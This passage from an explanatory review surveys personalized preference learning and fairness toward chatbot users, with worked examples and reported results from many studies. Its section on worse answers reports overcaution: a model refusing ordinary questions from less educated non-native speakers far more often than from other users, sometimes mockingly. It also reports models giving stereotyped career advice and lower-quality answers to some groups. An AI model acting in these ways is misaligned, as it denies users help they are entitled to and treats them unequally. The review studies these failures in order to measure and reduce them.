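| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
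| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| True rewards known | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Sharing features clearly helped very small minorities, but on mathematics MaxMin-RLHF did better once the minority supplied at least 15% of the data. MaxMin-RLHF's mathematics scores also rise and fall irregularly, which suggests that training runs vary by more than the reported errors of about 0.003. The models were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and formulas generated the preferences. Both methods optimize the same objective, so the comparison shows how well each learns a minority's preferences but doesn't test whether max-min is the right rule.

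Max-min also requires extra data to determine which group is worst off. Mukherjee and colleagues derive a sufficient amount of data, which grows as 1/Δ⁴, where Δ measures the gap between the worst-off group and the next one. Halving Δ multiplies this amount by 16.

Group robust preference optimization (Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) avoids reward models and minimizes the largest training loss of any group. The loss depends only on gaps between rewards, so adding a constant to the rewards doesn't change it. But the method shares a weakness with max-min, because groups with noisy choices have a high loss however good the policy is. The lowest possible average loss is 0.58 when type C users choose between medium and short summaries, compared with 0.09 when type A users choose between long and short ones. Minimizing the largest loss would therefore tend to focus on C, again because C is close to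 indifferent.

Brodkey and colleagues partly avoid this by judging each group against the best single policy for that group. If we apply max-min to each type's share of its best possible reward, the summary policy produces medium summaries 40% of the time and the other two lengths 30% each, so every type gets 40% of its maximum. Mild preferences no longer dominate, and the units cancel, but the result still depends on where the reward scale puts zero.

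### Why the weights matter even when the system sees the type

When the system knows each user's type, the formula for the best policy does not include population weights. The weights still matter in practice because the types share a model's parameters, so a change that helps one type can harm another.

Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and colleagues showing that a reward model that is linear in fixed features can give a lower score to the response that every judge prefers. This can happen because the model has to fit all comparisons with the same few parameters, and the comparisons that affect the loss most can outweigh a unanimous one.

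Overlapping groups create another conflict. A woman who is also a coffee expert belongs to two groups but gets only one response. A developer could train a separate policy for every combination of groups, but 20 yes-or-no labels allow more than a million combinations, most with very little data. Brodkey and colleagues instead keep one policy per group and combine the ones that apply to each user. Their guarantee for a group depends on how many comparisons its members supply. An equally strong guarantee therefore requires about 25 times as much data across all users for a group with 1% of users as for a group with 25%.

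In the summary example, the choice of rule matters again if the system sees every user's type but the developer can provide only two adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that change a model's behavior. With no penalty, the highest average comes from giving one adapter to A and the other to B. Type C has to use one of them and gets a reward of 0, even though C's preferences are known. Max-min would guarantee C its full reward of 1, for example by giving C its own adapter and letting A and B share the other at a reward of 2 each. If A and B stayed equally common, the average rule would give C medium summaries only if C outnumbered B by more than three to one.

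## How a policy is made to depend on the user

Developers could train a separate model for every user, but *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes this as computationally infeasible at scale. Instead, developers train shared components on many people's data and leave a small part to set for each user. This part may be a few numbers, a paragraph of text or a handful of past choices, and either the user supplies it or the system infers it.

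### Weights that the user supplies

The simplest approach is to ask users what they want. In Directional Preference Alignment (Wang et al., 2024), users give each feature of a response a numerical weight. The researchers first train a reward model that scores each feature separately. They then draw a random prompt and set of weights, write the weights into the prompt, and have the language model generate several responses. They keep the response with the highest weighted total and fine-tune the model to produce it given that prompt and those weights. Repeating this with many sets of weights trains one model for a whole population of users, so a new user only has to choose weights.

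The squares of the weights always add up to 1, as with 0.8 for helpfulness and −0.6 for verbosity, so the weights represent the balance between features but not how much the user cares overall. An earlier method let users request particular scores, such as 10 for helpfulness and 1 for verbosity. It could behave unpredictably when no response achieved both scores, as might happen with a request for a helpful summary of *Romeo and Juliet* in very few words. Weights avoid this problem because the policy only has to find the best available compromise.

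MATO, a more recent method from Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, needs no training at all. The user describes each preference in words, such as "use concise language", and gives it a weight. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step, MATO compares the probability of every possible next token with and without a given preference in the prompt. The logarithm of the ratio, times a constant, serves as the reward for that preference, much as in DPO. MATO then adjusts the weights as the response takes shape:

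new weight of preference k ∝ (stated weight of k) × exp(−(reward for k so far) / τ)

Suppose a user gives equal weight to expertise and accessibility, and the text so far has a reward of 2 for expertise and 1 for accessibility. With τ at 1, the weights become 0.27 and 0.73, so accessibility counts for more in choosing the next words. A larger τ keeps the weights closer to what the user asked for.

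Luo and colleagues tested MATO on 945 questions, each with four preferences, and had GPT-4o score the responses from 1 to 5 on each preference. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average score was 3.36 without the preferences, 3.97 with the preferences written in the prompt, and 4.08 with MATO. Most of the gain therefore came from telling the model what the user wanted. MATO was better than a plain prompt at following changes in the preference weights, but it took 0.16 seconds per token, about three times as long as a model trained in advance for particular preference weights.

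### Shared features with weights learned for each user

Many people cannot say how much weight they give to each quality, so other methods estimate the weights from their choices. As in film recommendation, the rewards form a table, with a row for each user and a column for each response. Nearly all of the table is empty, but if every row is a weighted sum of the same few features, a small number of choices per person can be enough to fill it in.

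*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single output of an existing reward model with several, one for each feature. Nobody names the features in advance. Training adjusts them together with every user's weights so that the weighted sums predict the recorded choices as well as possible. Each user's weights must be positive or zero and add up to 1. A feature such as "is long" can therefore never count against a response, so representing people who dislike length requires another feature, such as "is short". For a new user, the system keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights.

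*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar structure, in which each user is a mixture of a few prototypes. One version represents a user as an ideal point and gives higher rewards to responses closer to it. Another lets the ideal point depend on the prompt. *PAL* tests the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with a majority of users who preferred longer summaries and a minority who preferred shorter ones. With 10 choices from each new user, the reward model predicted their other choices 91.6% of the time, compared with 92.8% for users in the training data. Ordinary DPO was 55% accurate for new users, as was a personalized version of DPO that had reached 91% for users in its training data.

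These users' choices depended only on length, so the test shows that the method can quickly detect one clear difference between people. It is weaker evidence of how the method handles people who differ in many small ways.

### One update from a single choice

The effect of one choice is easy to calculate if we adjust the weights by a single step that reduces the Bradley-Terry loss:

new weights = old weights + η × (1 − p) × (features of chosen response − features of rejected response)

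Here p is the probability that the old weights gave to the user's actual choice, and η is the step size. The weights change very little when p is close to 1, and more as p falls.

In the summary example, the features are "is short", "is medium" and "is long". For a new user, the system might start with the population's average weights of 1.33, 1 and 1.33. The user then picks a short summary over a long one. The old weights gave this choice a probability of 50%, so with η at 1, the weight on short rises by 0.5 and the weight on long falls by 0.5:

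| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights before | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Weights after | 1.83 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Policy before (β = 1) | 37% | 26% | 37% |
| Policy after (β = 1) | 55% | 24% | 20% |

The choice also changes predictions about pairs this user has never seen. The predicted chance of picking short over medium rises from 58% to 70%. If the user is type B, who strongly favors short summaries, the expected reward rises from 1.74 to 2.46. But a type C user, who wants medium summaries and is indifferent between the other two, would also pick short over long half the time, and in that case their expected reward would fall slightly, from 0.26 to 0.24.

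A small step limits the effect of a misleading choice. Bose and colleagues instead look for the weights that best fit all of a new user's choices. With only this one choice, the best fit would put all the weight on "short", so the method needs several choices before its estimates are trustworthy.

### Why differences between users help the system learn

Disagreement between users causes errors when a developer pools anonymous choices, but it helps to separate one feature from another when the system links each person's choices.

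Suppose the features are brevity and caution, and the system has to learn how much of each an answer has. Answer P has a brevity of 3 and a caution of 1, and answer Q has the reverse. If every user gives both features a weight of 1, each answer is worth 4 to everyone, and each wins half the comparisons. The choices depend only on the totals, so the system can't tell which answer is the brief one. Adding users with weights of 2 and 2 would not help, because they weight the features in the same proportion.

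If the data also include users who care only about brevity, those users prefer P by two points and pick it 88% of the time, which shows that P is briefer. Since P and Q have equal totals, Q must be more cautious. The system can now work out what to give someone who cares only about caution, even if the data include no such user. This works because the weights (1, 1) and (1, 0) span the plane, so any other pair of weights is a linear combination of them.

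Kang turns this idea into a theorem about a system that repeatedly answers users, observes their choices and updates its estimates. The system's regret is the reward that users lose when its top-ranked response is not their favorite. According to the theorem, total regret stays below a fixed limit, however long the system runs, exactly when users' weights together span the reward directions that can change the best response. If they do not, the regret of any learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions. Logarithmic regret doubles between the thousandth interaction and the millionth, so the system keeps making mistakes, although they become rarer.

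The system only needs to learn about preferences that can change the best response. If all the available answers were equally cautious, it would lose nothing by not learning how much a user values caution. Weights that span every feature are therefore sufficient but not always necessary.

Kang ran simulations with 10 users and 10 features, in which almost all the regret came early. The main simulation's population met the diversity condition, so the result does not show what happens when the condition fails. The "only if" part of the theorem may matter less in practice than it suggests, because Kang assumes that each user's favorite response beats every alternative by a fixed margin. Two reward models that give nearly identical scores must then pick the same favorites. Kang's result for a fixed dataset uses this and the other background assumptions to get a similarly fast rate without requiring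 diversity. The theorems cover a fixed list of users who keep returning, but diversity is probably most valuable for newcomers, whose weights may differ from any the system has seen.

### A hidden variable inferred from a few choices

Fitting weights step by step ignores which combinations of tastes are common. If the system already knew the three types in the summary example, it could use Bayes' rule instead. After the user picked short over long, the probability of type B would rise from 33% to 65%, type C would stay at 33%, and type A would fall to 1%. The next summary would be short 78% of the time, compared with 55% after the single weight update.

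Real systems do not have a list of user types, but they can learn to make a similar inference. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early method for language models. An encoder network takes a few of a user's choices and outputs a probability distribution over a hidden variable, a short list of numbers that represents the user's tastes. The reward model and the policy both take this variable as an extra input.

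The encoder and the reward model are trained together. The training objective favors accurate predictions of the user's choices and penalizes distributions that are far from a common starting distribution. The data only need to show that several choices came from the same person. For a new user, the encoder takes the available choices as input, without further training. If the resulting distribution is wide, there is still uncertainty about the user, and the system can select the next comparison to reduce it.

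This approach also has the problem of units, because the learned rewards can be much larger for some users than for others, which makes it hard to train one policy for everyone. Poddar and colleagues addressed this by keeping all users' rewards within the same bounds. They found that their models predicted preferences 10–25% better than existing methods on language tasks.

### A written summary of the user

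Users cannot interpret, check or correct a list of hidden numbers. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the numbers with text. In its method, PLUS, a language model summarizes a user's preferences and characteristics from their past conversations and choices. A reward model then takes the summary as input, along with the prompt and response. Reinforcement learning trains the summarizing model to write summaries that make the reward model more accurate, while the reward model learns to use them.

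For a new user, the system writes a new summary and leaves both models unchanged. A developer can also put the summary in the prompt of a model they cannot retrain. GPT-4o's responses with a PLUS summary won 72% of comparisons with its default responses. Chat assistants' memory summaries work similarly, although a summary written to record facts may leave out what is most useful for predicting preferences.

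### Examples in the prompt

Another method is to show the model some of the user's past choices instead of a summary. A language model can often continue a pattern from a few examples in its prompt, which is known as in-context learning. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to do this better with preferences. Each training step puts several of one user's choices in the prompt, adds a new question, and adjusts the model, with a loss similar to DPO's, to favor the response that this user would choose. By training on many users, the model learns to use such examples in general. A new user then only has to label a few pairs, and the model's parameters stay the same.

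Few datasets contain many choices from each of many people, so Singh and colleagues generated over a million simulated choices. They used language models to play people with descriptions based on age, gender and location. These descriptions were often so vague that a simulated person might prefer a vegan cake in one comparison and a steakhouse in another. When a description didn't determine the choice, the researchers had the model choose at random and add a detail to the description, so that later choices would be consistent.

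The test of the method used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 1,500 simulated users. An automatic judge preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's 83% of the time, compared with 63% when the original model received the examples without training. Having the trained model write a description of the user before answering raised the figure to 90%, close to the 91% it reached when given the true description. But the number of choices limits how finely the model can tell users apart. Four choices between two responses can distinguish at most 16 kinds of user, and eight can distinguish at most 256.

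A model may also use the examples in the wrong way. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, trained reward models with a user's past choices in the prompt and then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels. The swapped examples described a person with the opposite tastes, yet the models kept about 86% of their initially correct predictions. The models did use the examples somehow, since including them raised one model's accuracy on its training data from 48% to 97%. The researchers suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked.

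Their alternative uses each past choice to directly update a small part of the reward model's parameters. As in the worked update above, the change points from the rejected response toward the chosen one, but its size doesn't depend on how surprising the choice was. After the labels were swapped, 78% of the predictions changed.

### Does it improve predictions?

Published gains in predicting people's choices are often large. Nam and colleagues found that PLUS was 11–77% more accurate than a standard Bradley-Terry reward model. The upper figure must be a relative gain, since guessing between two responses is already right half the time. For example, an increase from 50% to 88% is a relative gain of about 77%.

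Later tests have been less favorable. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues retested PLUS with small models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, its relative gains over an unpersonalized model were below 4% on all three datasets. Variational preference learning was also close to the unpersonalized model:

| Accuracy with a 0.5-billion-parameter model | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
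| Variational preference learning | 50.2% | 57.7% | 50.1% |
| PLUS | 51.8% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| Examples in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| Choices written into the parameters | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

The last row shows that the simulated users' choices were predictable, so the datasets don't explain the other methods' poor results. But the researchers were comparing those methods with their own, and larger models might make better use of summaries and examples.

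Rezk and colleagues found a similar pattern with real people. On the PRISM dataset, none of the seven personalized reward models they tested predicted new users' choices as well as a single model trained on everyone. The shared model was right 64.5% of the time on the full test set, and the personalized ones ranged from 49% to 63%. PRISM participants each supplied about 15–22 comparisons on average, which is little data to learn one person's tastes from.

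### Does better prediction lead to better responses?

A reward model only scores responses, so the system still needs a way to produce a response that scores well. Rezk and colleagues studied reward-guided decoding, which leaves the language model unchanged and selects each token by

log(probability of the token) + λ × (personalized reward of the text so far)

This is a token-by-token version of the formula for the best policy, with λ in place of 1/β. It can go wrong because a reward model trained on complete responses has to score unfinished ones.

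The researchers checked whether the reward models that predicted choices best also gave the best results during decoding. They first tested whether the combined score used in decoding ranked a user's preferred response above the rejected one. On Reddit summaries, the correlation between reward model accuracy and decoding score accuracy was only 0.08–0.31 on Kendall's scale, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. This means that if you compared two methods, the one with the more accurate reward model would also have the more accurate decoding score only about 54–66% of the time. LoRe was an exception, as its reward model was right 83% of the time and its decoding score 81%, well above the 62–65% of the unmodified language models, though here too users differed in one simple way.

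Ranking two finished texts is still not the same as writing a good one. To test the writing itself, Rezk and colleagues used research papers. Each author's past titles served as evidence of their taste, and the model had to write a title for another of their abstracts. The researchers then measured how many words the new title shared with the author's real one, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model size (parameters) | No guidance | Shared reward model | Best personalized reward model | Similar past examples in the prompt |
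|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.3 | 41.4 | 41.4 | 40.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 43.8 | 45.5 | 45.5 | 44.0 |
| 3 billion | 44.9 | 45.1 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| 7 billion | 45.5 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 48.9 |

Reward models helped a little at every model size, but a personalized reward model did no better than one shared by everyone, so the gain did not come from personalization. Prompting with plain examples did worse than reward-guided decoding with the two smaller models and better with the two larger ones, which fits the finding that small models fail to learn from the labels in their prompts. Writing a title in an author's style may also be easier than predicting a choice, because the model can imitate the chosen titles without having learned why the author would reject others. Some of the gain from examples could come from seeing what research titles in that field look like, since the unguided model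 saw none.

Rezk and colleagues also explain how results in earlier evaluations could look so much better. Researchers sometimes used the same reward model to guide a model and to judge its output. One reward model scored titles generated with its guidance above unguided ones in almost 100% of cases, although the guided titles were slightly worse on word overlap at three of the four model sizes.

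### Do people prefer personalized responses?

Studies with real users have had mixed results. Singh and colleagues recruited 50 people, who first labeled some pairs of responses and then compared personalized answers with unpersonalized ones on 11 new questions. Participants preferred the personalized answer 68% of the time over one from the original model, and 72% of the time over one from a model fine-tuned on the same kind of data. The questions were the kind people might ask a travel agent or a friend, such as what hobby to take up.

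Personalization may not account for all of this advantage. In the tests with simulated users, a model with ordinary preference training beat the original model 72% of the time. The study with real people did not include that comparison.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), published in October, tested personalization in a setting closer to everyday use. Its 87 participants built a profile from their ChatGPT history and recent events in their lives. The researchers took questions that each person had previously asked ChatGPT and had a current model answer them twice, once with nine relevant entries from the profile and once without. They also varied how strongly the instructions encouraged the model to use the entries. After the researchers removed unreliable responses, 821 judgments remained:

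| | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memory only if it clearly helps | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memory where relevant (ordinary) | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memory whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |
| Ordinary instructions, GPT-5.2 | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Ordinary instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |
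| Ordinary instructions, Claude Opus 5 | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |

Under ordinary instructions, the difference of about three percentage points could be due to chance, so the study gives no evidence that memory helped on average and doesn't show that it did harm. Results differed greatly between models. People tended to prefer GPT's and Claude's answers with memory and Gemini's without it.

These percentages don't describe typical conversations, because the study used only the 15 of 100 questions per participant on which memory changed the answer most. This left out cases where a model used memory lightly or not at all. Participants' judgments were also noisy. When ten of them repeated some comparisons three days later, they favored the same answer only 68% of the time.

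### Reconciling the results

Much of the apparent conflict comes from who judges the answers. In the memory study, on comparisons where people had a clear preference, GPT-5.2 chose the answer with memory 67% of the time, while people chose it 45% of the time. An automatic judge that can see the user's profile seems to reward an answer for using it. Singh and colleagues' win rate also fell, from an average of 87% with automatic judges and simulated users to about 70% with real people. Gains measured only by automatic judges, including MATO's, are therefore likely overstated.

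The systems also received different evidence. Singh and colleagues' participants had just chosen between answers to similar questions, so the model had direct evidence of their preferences. The profiles in the memory study consisted largely of facts about people's lives, which were only indirect evidence of what they would want. In that study, a model built to predict participants' choices showed that people tended to favor the answer with memory if the memories were relevant to the question, and to reject it if it assumed more about them than they had said. But the two strongest predictors were unrelated to memory: people preferred the longer answer and the one with more headings.

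Personalization has worked best where people differ sharply in something the system can easily detect, such as preferred summary length, and where the system has data on their choices between answers. Neither condition is common in everyday use, where most of what an assistant stores is other kinds of information. The best policy would ignore any information about the user that doesn't help. In the memory study, which compared three sets of instructions, people liked the answers less the more the instructions pushed the model to use information about them. This suggests that current models do not reliably ignore unhelpful information on their own.

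## What it means to treat users fairly

A system that adapts to its users treats some of them differently, and not every difference is fair. Research on fairness in AI has mostly concerned people whom a system judges, such as applicants whose résumés it screens. Chatbot users are more likely to want help with a résumé than to be screening one. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) studied fairness toward these users, which they call first-person fairness.

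Treating users fairly can mean giving different groups the same responses, equally good responses, responses that suit them equally well, or responses that are equally safe for them. These standards conflict, so a system that meets one perfectly may fail another.

### Four standards

Let g be the group a user belongs to, such as an age band or a gender, and let π(y | x, g) be the probability that a user in group g who sends prompt x gets response y. The standards are:

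- **Identical responses:** π(y | x, g) = π(y | x, g′) for every prompt, every response and every two groups.
- **Equal quality:** the average of q(x, y) is the same for every group. The score q ignores the user's tastes. For example, it might be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or a refusal.
- **Equal fit:** the average of r(x, y, u) / r_max(x, u) is the same for every group, where r_max is the highest reward that any response could give that user.
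- **Equal protection:** the average of h(x, y, u) stays below the same limit for every group, where h is the probability that the user comes to harm by acting on the response, times the severity of the harm.

To test for identical responses, a researcher sends the same prompt many times for each group, changing nothing else, and compares how often each response appears. A single pair proves little because responses are partly random. The distance between the two groups' response distributions, ½ Σ_y |π(y | x, g) − π(y | x, g′)|, is 0 if they match and 1 if they have no response in common. Equal quality is easiest to test with questions that have known answers. Testing equal fit requires users' choices or ratings, and testing equal protection requires a judge who knows the user's circumstances and can estimate what would happen if the user followed the advice.

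A system that answers every question wrongly gives all users equal quality, so average quality matters as well as the gaps between averages. Whether a system fits users equally well also depends on the zero point of the reward scale, which users' choices do not reveal.

In the summary example, the shared policy gives all three types of user identical responses, but types A and B get 43% of their highest possible reward and type C gets 26%. If the system is given each user's type, everyone is better off, but the responses are no longer identical and still fit some types better than others.

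### How the standards conflict

The best policy for a group depends on its members' average preference weights, w̄_k(g). Dividing one group's best policy by another's and taking the logarithm gives

log(π*(y | x, g) / π*(y | x, g′)) = (1/β) Σ_k (w̄_k(g) − w̄_k(g′)) r_k(x, y) + constant

The constant is the same for every response, so the two groups share a best policy only if the sum is also the same for every response. If the groups differ only in how much they value brevity, and some candidate responses are shorter than others, the same policy cannot be best for both.

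Suppose a summarization service has equally many users in the north and the south. In the north, 60% of users are type B, who want short summaries, 20% are type A, who want long ones, and 20% are type C. In the south, the shares of types A and B are swapped. If the system sees only the region and β is 1, its best policy gives northern users a short summary 69% of the time and a long one 14% of the time, and swaps these rates in the south. The distance between the two regions' distributions of summaries is 0.55. Each region's average reward is 1.94, compared with 1.47 under the best policy that treats both regions identically. Identical treatment therefore lowers each region's average reward by about a quarter, although northern users who want long summaries would prefer it.

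Giving everyone the same response can also make quality unequal, because the correct answer sometimes depends on who is asking. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, give the example of the military draft in the United States, which applies to men but not to women. If a man and a woman both ask whether they could be drafted, the same answer will misinform one of them. The paper introduces a benchmark of 16,000 questions to measure whether models recognize differences between groups where they matter, and tests ten models on it. It finds that this ability is a separate dimension of fairness, and that existing methods for reducing bias may make it worse. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) agrees that current models do poorly on such questions, but challenges the usual conclusion that they lack the ability.

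A response that fits what a user wants can look like a poor one. Eloundou and colleagues had a model score responses on nine criteria, including completeness and conciseness. A user who asks for two lines will get a less complete answer than one who doesn't, and a test that measured only completeness would count this as a failure. Giving users what they want can also conflict with protecting them, as when a user with a worrying symptom prefers a reassuring reply.

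*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) proposes that companies put less effort into enforcing one fairness outcome and more into gathering information about how their systems behave, so that people can later act on it in a particular context. This approach suits a general assistant, whose developer cannot know in advance which standard matters most in each conversation. But after measuring differences, the developer still has to decide which ones to remove.

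### A welcome difference and an unwelcome one

Suppose two users send the same request, "Explain how vaccines work." One has told the assistant to use plain language and gets an explanation without technical terms. The other hasn't and gets a more technical one. Few people would object to this difference, provided both explanations are accurate.

Suppose Mary and John both write, "I like biology and helping people. What career should I consider?" The assistant knows only their names. It suggests nursing to Mary and medicine to John, a pattern that Eloundou and colleagues use to illustrate a harmful stereotype.

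Both pairs of users get different responses to identical prompts, but for different reasons. Let s be what a user has said about how the assistant should respond. A weaker version of the rule on identical responses is

π(y | x, s, g) = π(y | x, s, g′)

This allows the response to depend on a stated preference, but not on the user's group once that preference is known. The vaccine explanations pass, because a man and a woman who both asked for plain language would get the same kind of explanation. The career advice fails, because changing the name from Mary to John changes the advice. An assistant would also fail if it used simpler language for Mary when she had not asked for it, so whether simpler language is acceptable depends on what caused it.

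Equal fit would not rule out giving Mary and John different career advice. If women in the training data chose answers about nursing slightly more often than men did, the objective would favor this difference, and average fit might rise. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that someone could defend demographic personalization on the grounds that it maximizes users' expected utility. They reply that nobody can reliably infer demographic traits from a name.

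Even a correct inference would probably help little. *RealCompanion* (2026) cites a study of 124 people in which demographic traits explained only about 1.5% of the variation in how similarly two people responded, so advice based on a group label would often amount to stereotyping. The potential losses are also larger than when an assistant adjusts the detail of an explanation. A user who finds an explanation too plain can ask for more detail, but Mary can't know that the assistant would have suggested medicine to John. If thousands of women get the same advice, the assistant reinforces the stereotype without any of them noticing.

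The weaker rule is still sometimes too strict, because it would forbid different answers about the draft and extra protection for teenagers, neither of which depends on a stated preference. A developer therefore needs exceptions for cases where group membership changes which answer is true or how dangerous it is. Other cases are unclear. Eloundou and colleagues found that requests for restaurant recommendations were unusually likely to bring out racial stereotypes, such as when a model suggested an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. A model can't tell from the name whether a user would welcome or resent this.

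### Changing only the user's name

In 2024, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. To find out whether names changed its answers, Eloundou and colleagues took the first messages of real conversations and had six OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, answer them as if the user had a different name. The study covered 1.1 million prompts and names associated with two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. The researchers then showed GPT-4o pairs of responses without the names and asked it whether giving one response to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype.

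Some pairs will look stereotyped by chance. One user had asked for five projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If women and men each get education projects half the time, then in 25% of pairs the woman gets education and the man gets engineering, although the name has no effect. The reverse also happens in 25% of pairs, so the researchers subtract one rate from the other. In general, if a share p of women and a share q of men get the response associated with women, the net rate is

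p(1 − q) − q(1 − p) = p − q

The net rate is the gap between the two groups. If 60% of women and 40% of men got education projects, the stereotyped pairing would occur 36% of the time and its reverse 16%, for a net rate of 20%. A small change in wording can remove such a gap. When the researchers changed "5" to "some" in the ECE prompt, the difference between two names disappeared.

Averaged over random English prompts, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. This average includes many requests that leave little room for a stereotype, such as simple calculations, and rates were higher on open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2% when users asked it to write a story, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. Rates were also about twice as high when the user's name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from custom instructions.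 Since ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, even a rate below 0.1% could affect many conversations.

Across four models and several tasks, stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times less common in the finished models than in the same models before reinforcement learning. The researchers also checked whether quality depended on the name and found no statistically significant difference by gender or race, but they report this check only for GPT-4o mini, with GPT-4o as the judge.

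The gender results are the most reliable, because GPT-4o's ratings agreed most closely with those of human raters, with a correlation of 0.86. For the racial comparisons with White names, the correlations were 0.75 for Asian names, 0.67 for Black names and 0.34 for Hispanic names. All six models are now several generations old. Because the method changes the name but keeps the prompt the same, it also cannot detect disadvantages that arise because groups write their prompts differently.

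### Worse answers for some users

Larger gaps appeared when researchers gave models more information about the user than a name. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams. The researchers put a short biography of the user before the questions, varying the user's education, fluency in English and country of origin.

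On questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers of English than when given no biography. On the science questions, Claude was clearly worse for less educated users, Llama was somewhat worse for less educated non-native speakers, and GPT-4 showed no significant drop. Accuracy fell most for users with both traits. Country mattered less among highly educated users. GPT-4 and Llama performed about equally well for Americans, Iranians and Chinese in this group, while Claude did worse for Iranians.

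Claude also refused to answer less educated non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when it saw no biography. It often answered the same questions correctly for other users. Of the refusals to less educated users that the researchers examined, 44% were condescending or mocking, and some imitated broken English. In others, Claude wrote that the question seemed outside the user's experience and that it didn't want to mislead them. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that preference training may discourage a model from answering people it might misinform. If so, an attempt to protect these users gave them worse service.

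The researchers used a language model to write most of the biographies and warn that these may be caricatures that exaggerate the effect. Several newer studies approach the question differently.

*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Costa Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether descriptions of a programmer affect the code a model writes. The 18 descriptions combined three nationalities, three genders and two levels of experience, none of which should affect whether a program works. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 67.6% of 1,055 problems without a description and 66.0% on average with one. It did worse with all 18 descriptions. The only statistically significant drop was to 64.0%, for a junior, non-binary Indian developer. All 18 comparisons use the same set of answers without a description, so an unusually good result in that set would make every description look harmful.

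By contrast, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored higher when it had a description, averaging 41.2% compared with 36.7% without one. But the model failed to finish 275 answers without a description and about 203 with each description, which may explain the improvement. The study therefore offers only weak evidence that a programmer's background changes whether the code works.

The paper offers stronger evidence that a user's background changes how the code looks. Gemini's programs scored 76 on an index of how easy code is to maintain when it had no description of the user, 71 to 73 for senior developers, and 66 to 70 for junior ones. The paper's summary calls these effects negligible, although seven are medium and two are large by its own scale. The index penalizes longer programs, so explanatory comments that a beginner might welcome could lower the score. The lower scores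 for junior developers could then partly reflect code that suits them better. This explanation is less convincing for differences by nationality and gender. Junior developers from Spain and Brazil got lower scores than those from India, and women got slightly lower scores than men in most comparisons. GPT-OSS-120B showed no significant differences on the index.

Gemini also opened about two thirds of its responses with a greeting that reflected the user's culture, such as "Hola" or "Namaste". Gupta and colleagues tried five ways of presenting the description and chose the one that produced the most references to the user's background, so such references are probably less common in everyday use.

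### Saying who you are and sounding like it

People rarely announce their race or education before asking a question, but their writing may suggest it. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared stated identity with dialect as signals to two small open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B. They asked the models to complete sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts the user said they were Black, White or Singaporean, and in others the instruction was in African American English or Singaporean English.

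When the user said he was Black, the models refused more often, and their answers were less similar to the original Wikipedia text. When the instruction was in dialect, refusals fell almost to zero, and the answers were slightly closer to the original than those for standard English but more negative in tone, especially about politics and religion. Dialect speakers did better if fairness means equal quality, since they got more answers, but they may have done worse if it means equal protection, since the models filtered less of what those users saw. Similarity to Wikipedia is only a rough measure of accuracy, and the researchers wrote the dialect instructions with help from a language model instead of collecting them from native speakers.

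In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) studied fluency on a larger scale. They had a model translate writing requests that Chinese speakers had sent to chatbots into English at several levels of skill, varying content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and spelling separately. They collected responses from 34 open-weight models to 5,000 of the translations. Another model rated each response from 1 to 5 based on what the user had wanted, as shown by an accurate translation of the request.

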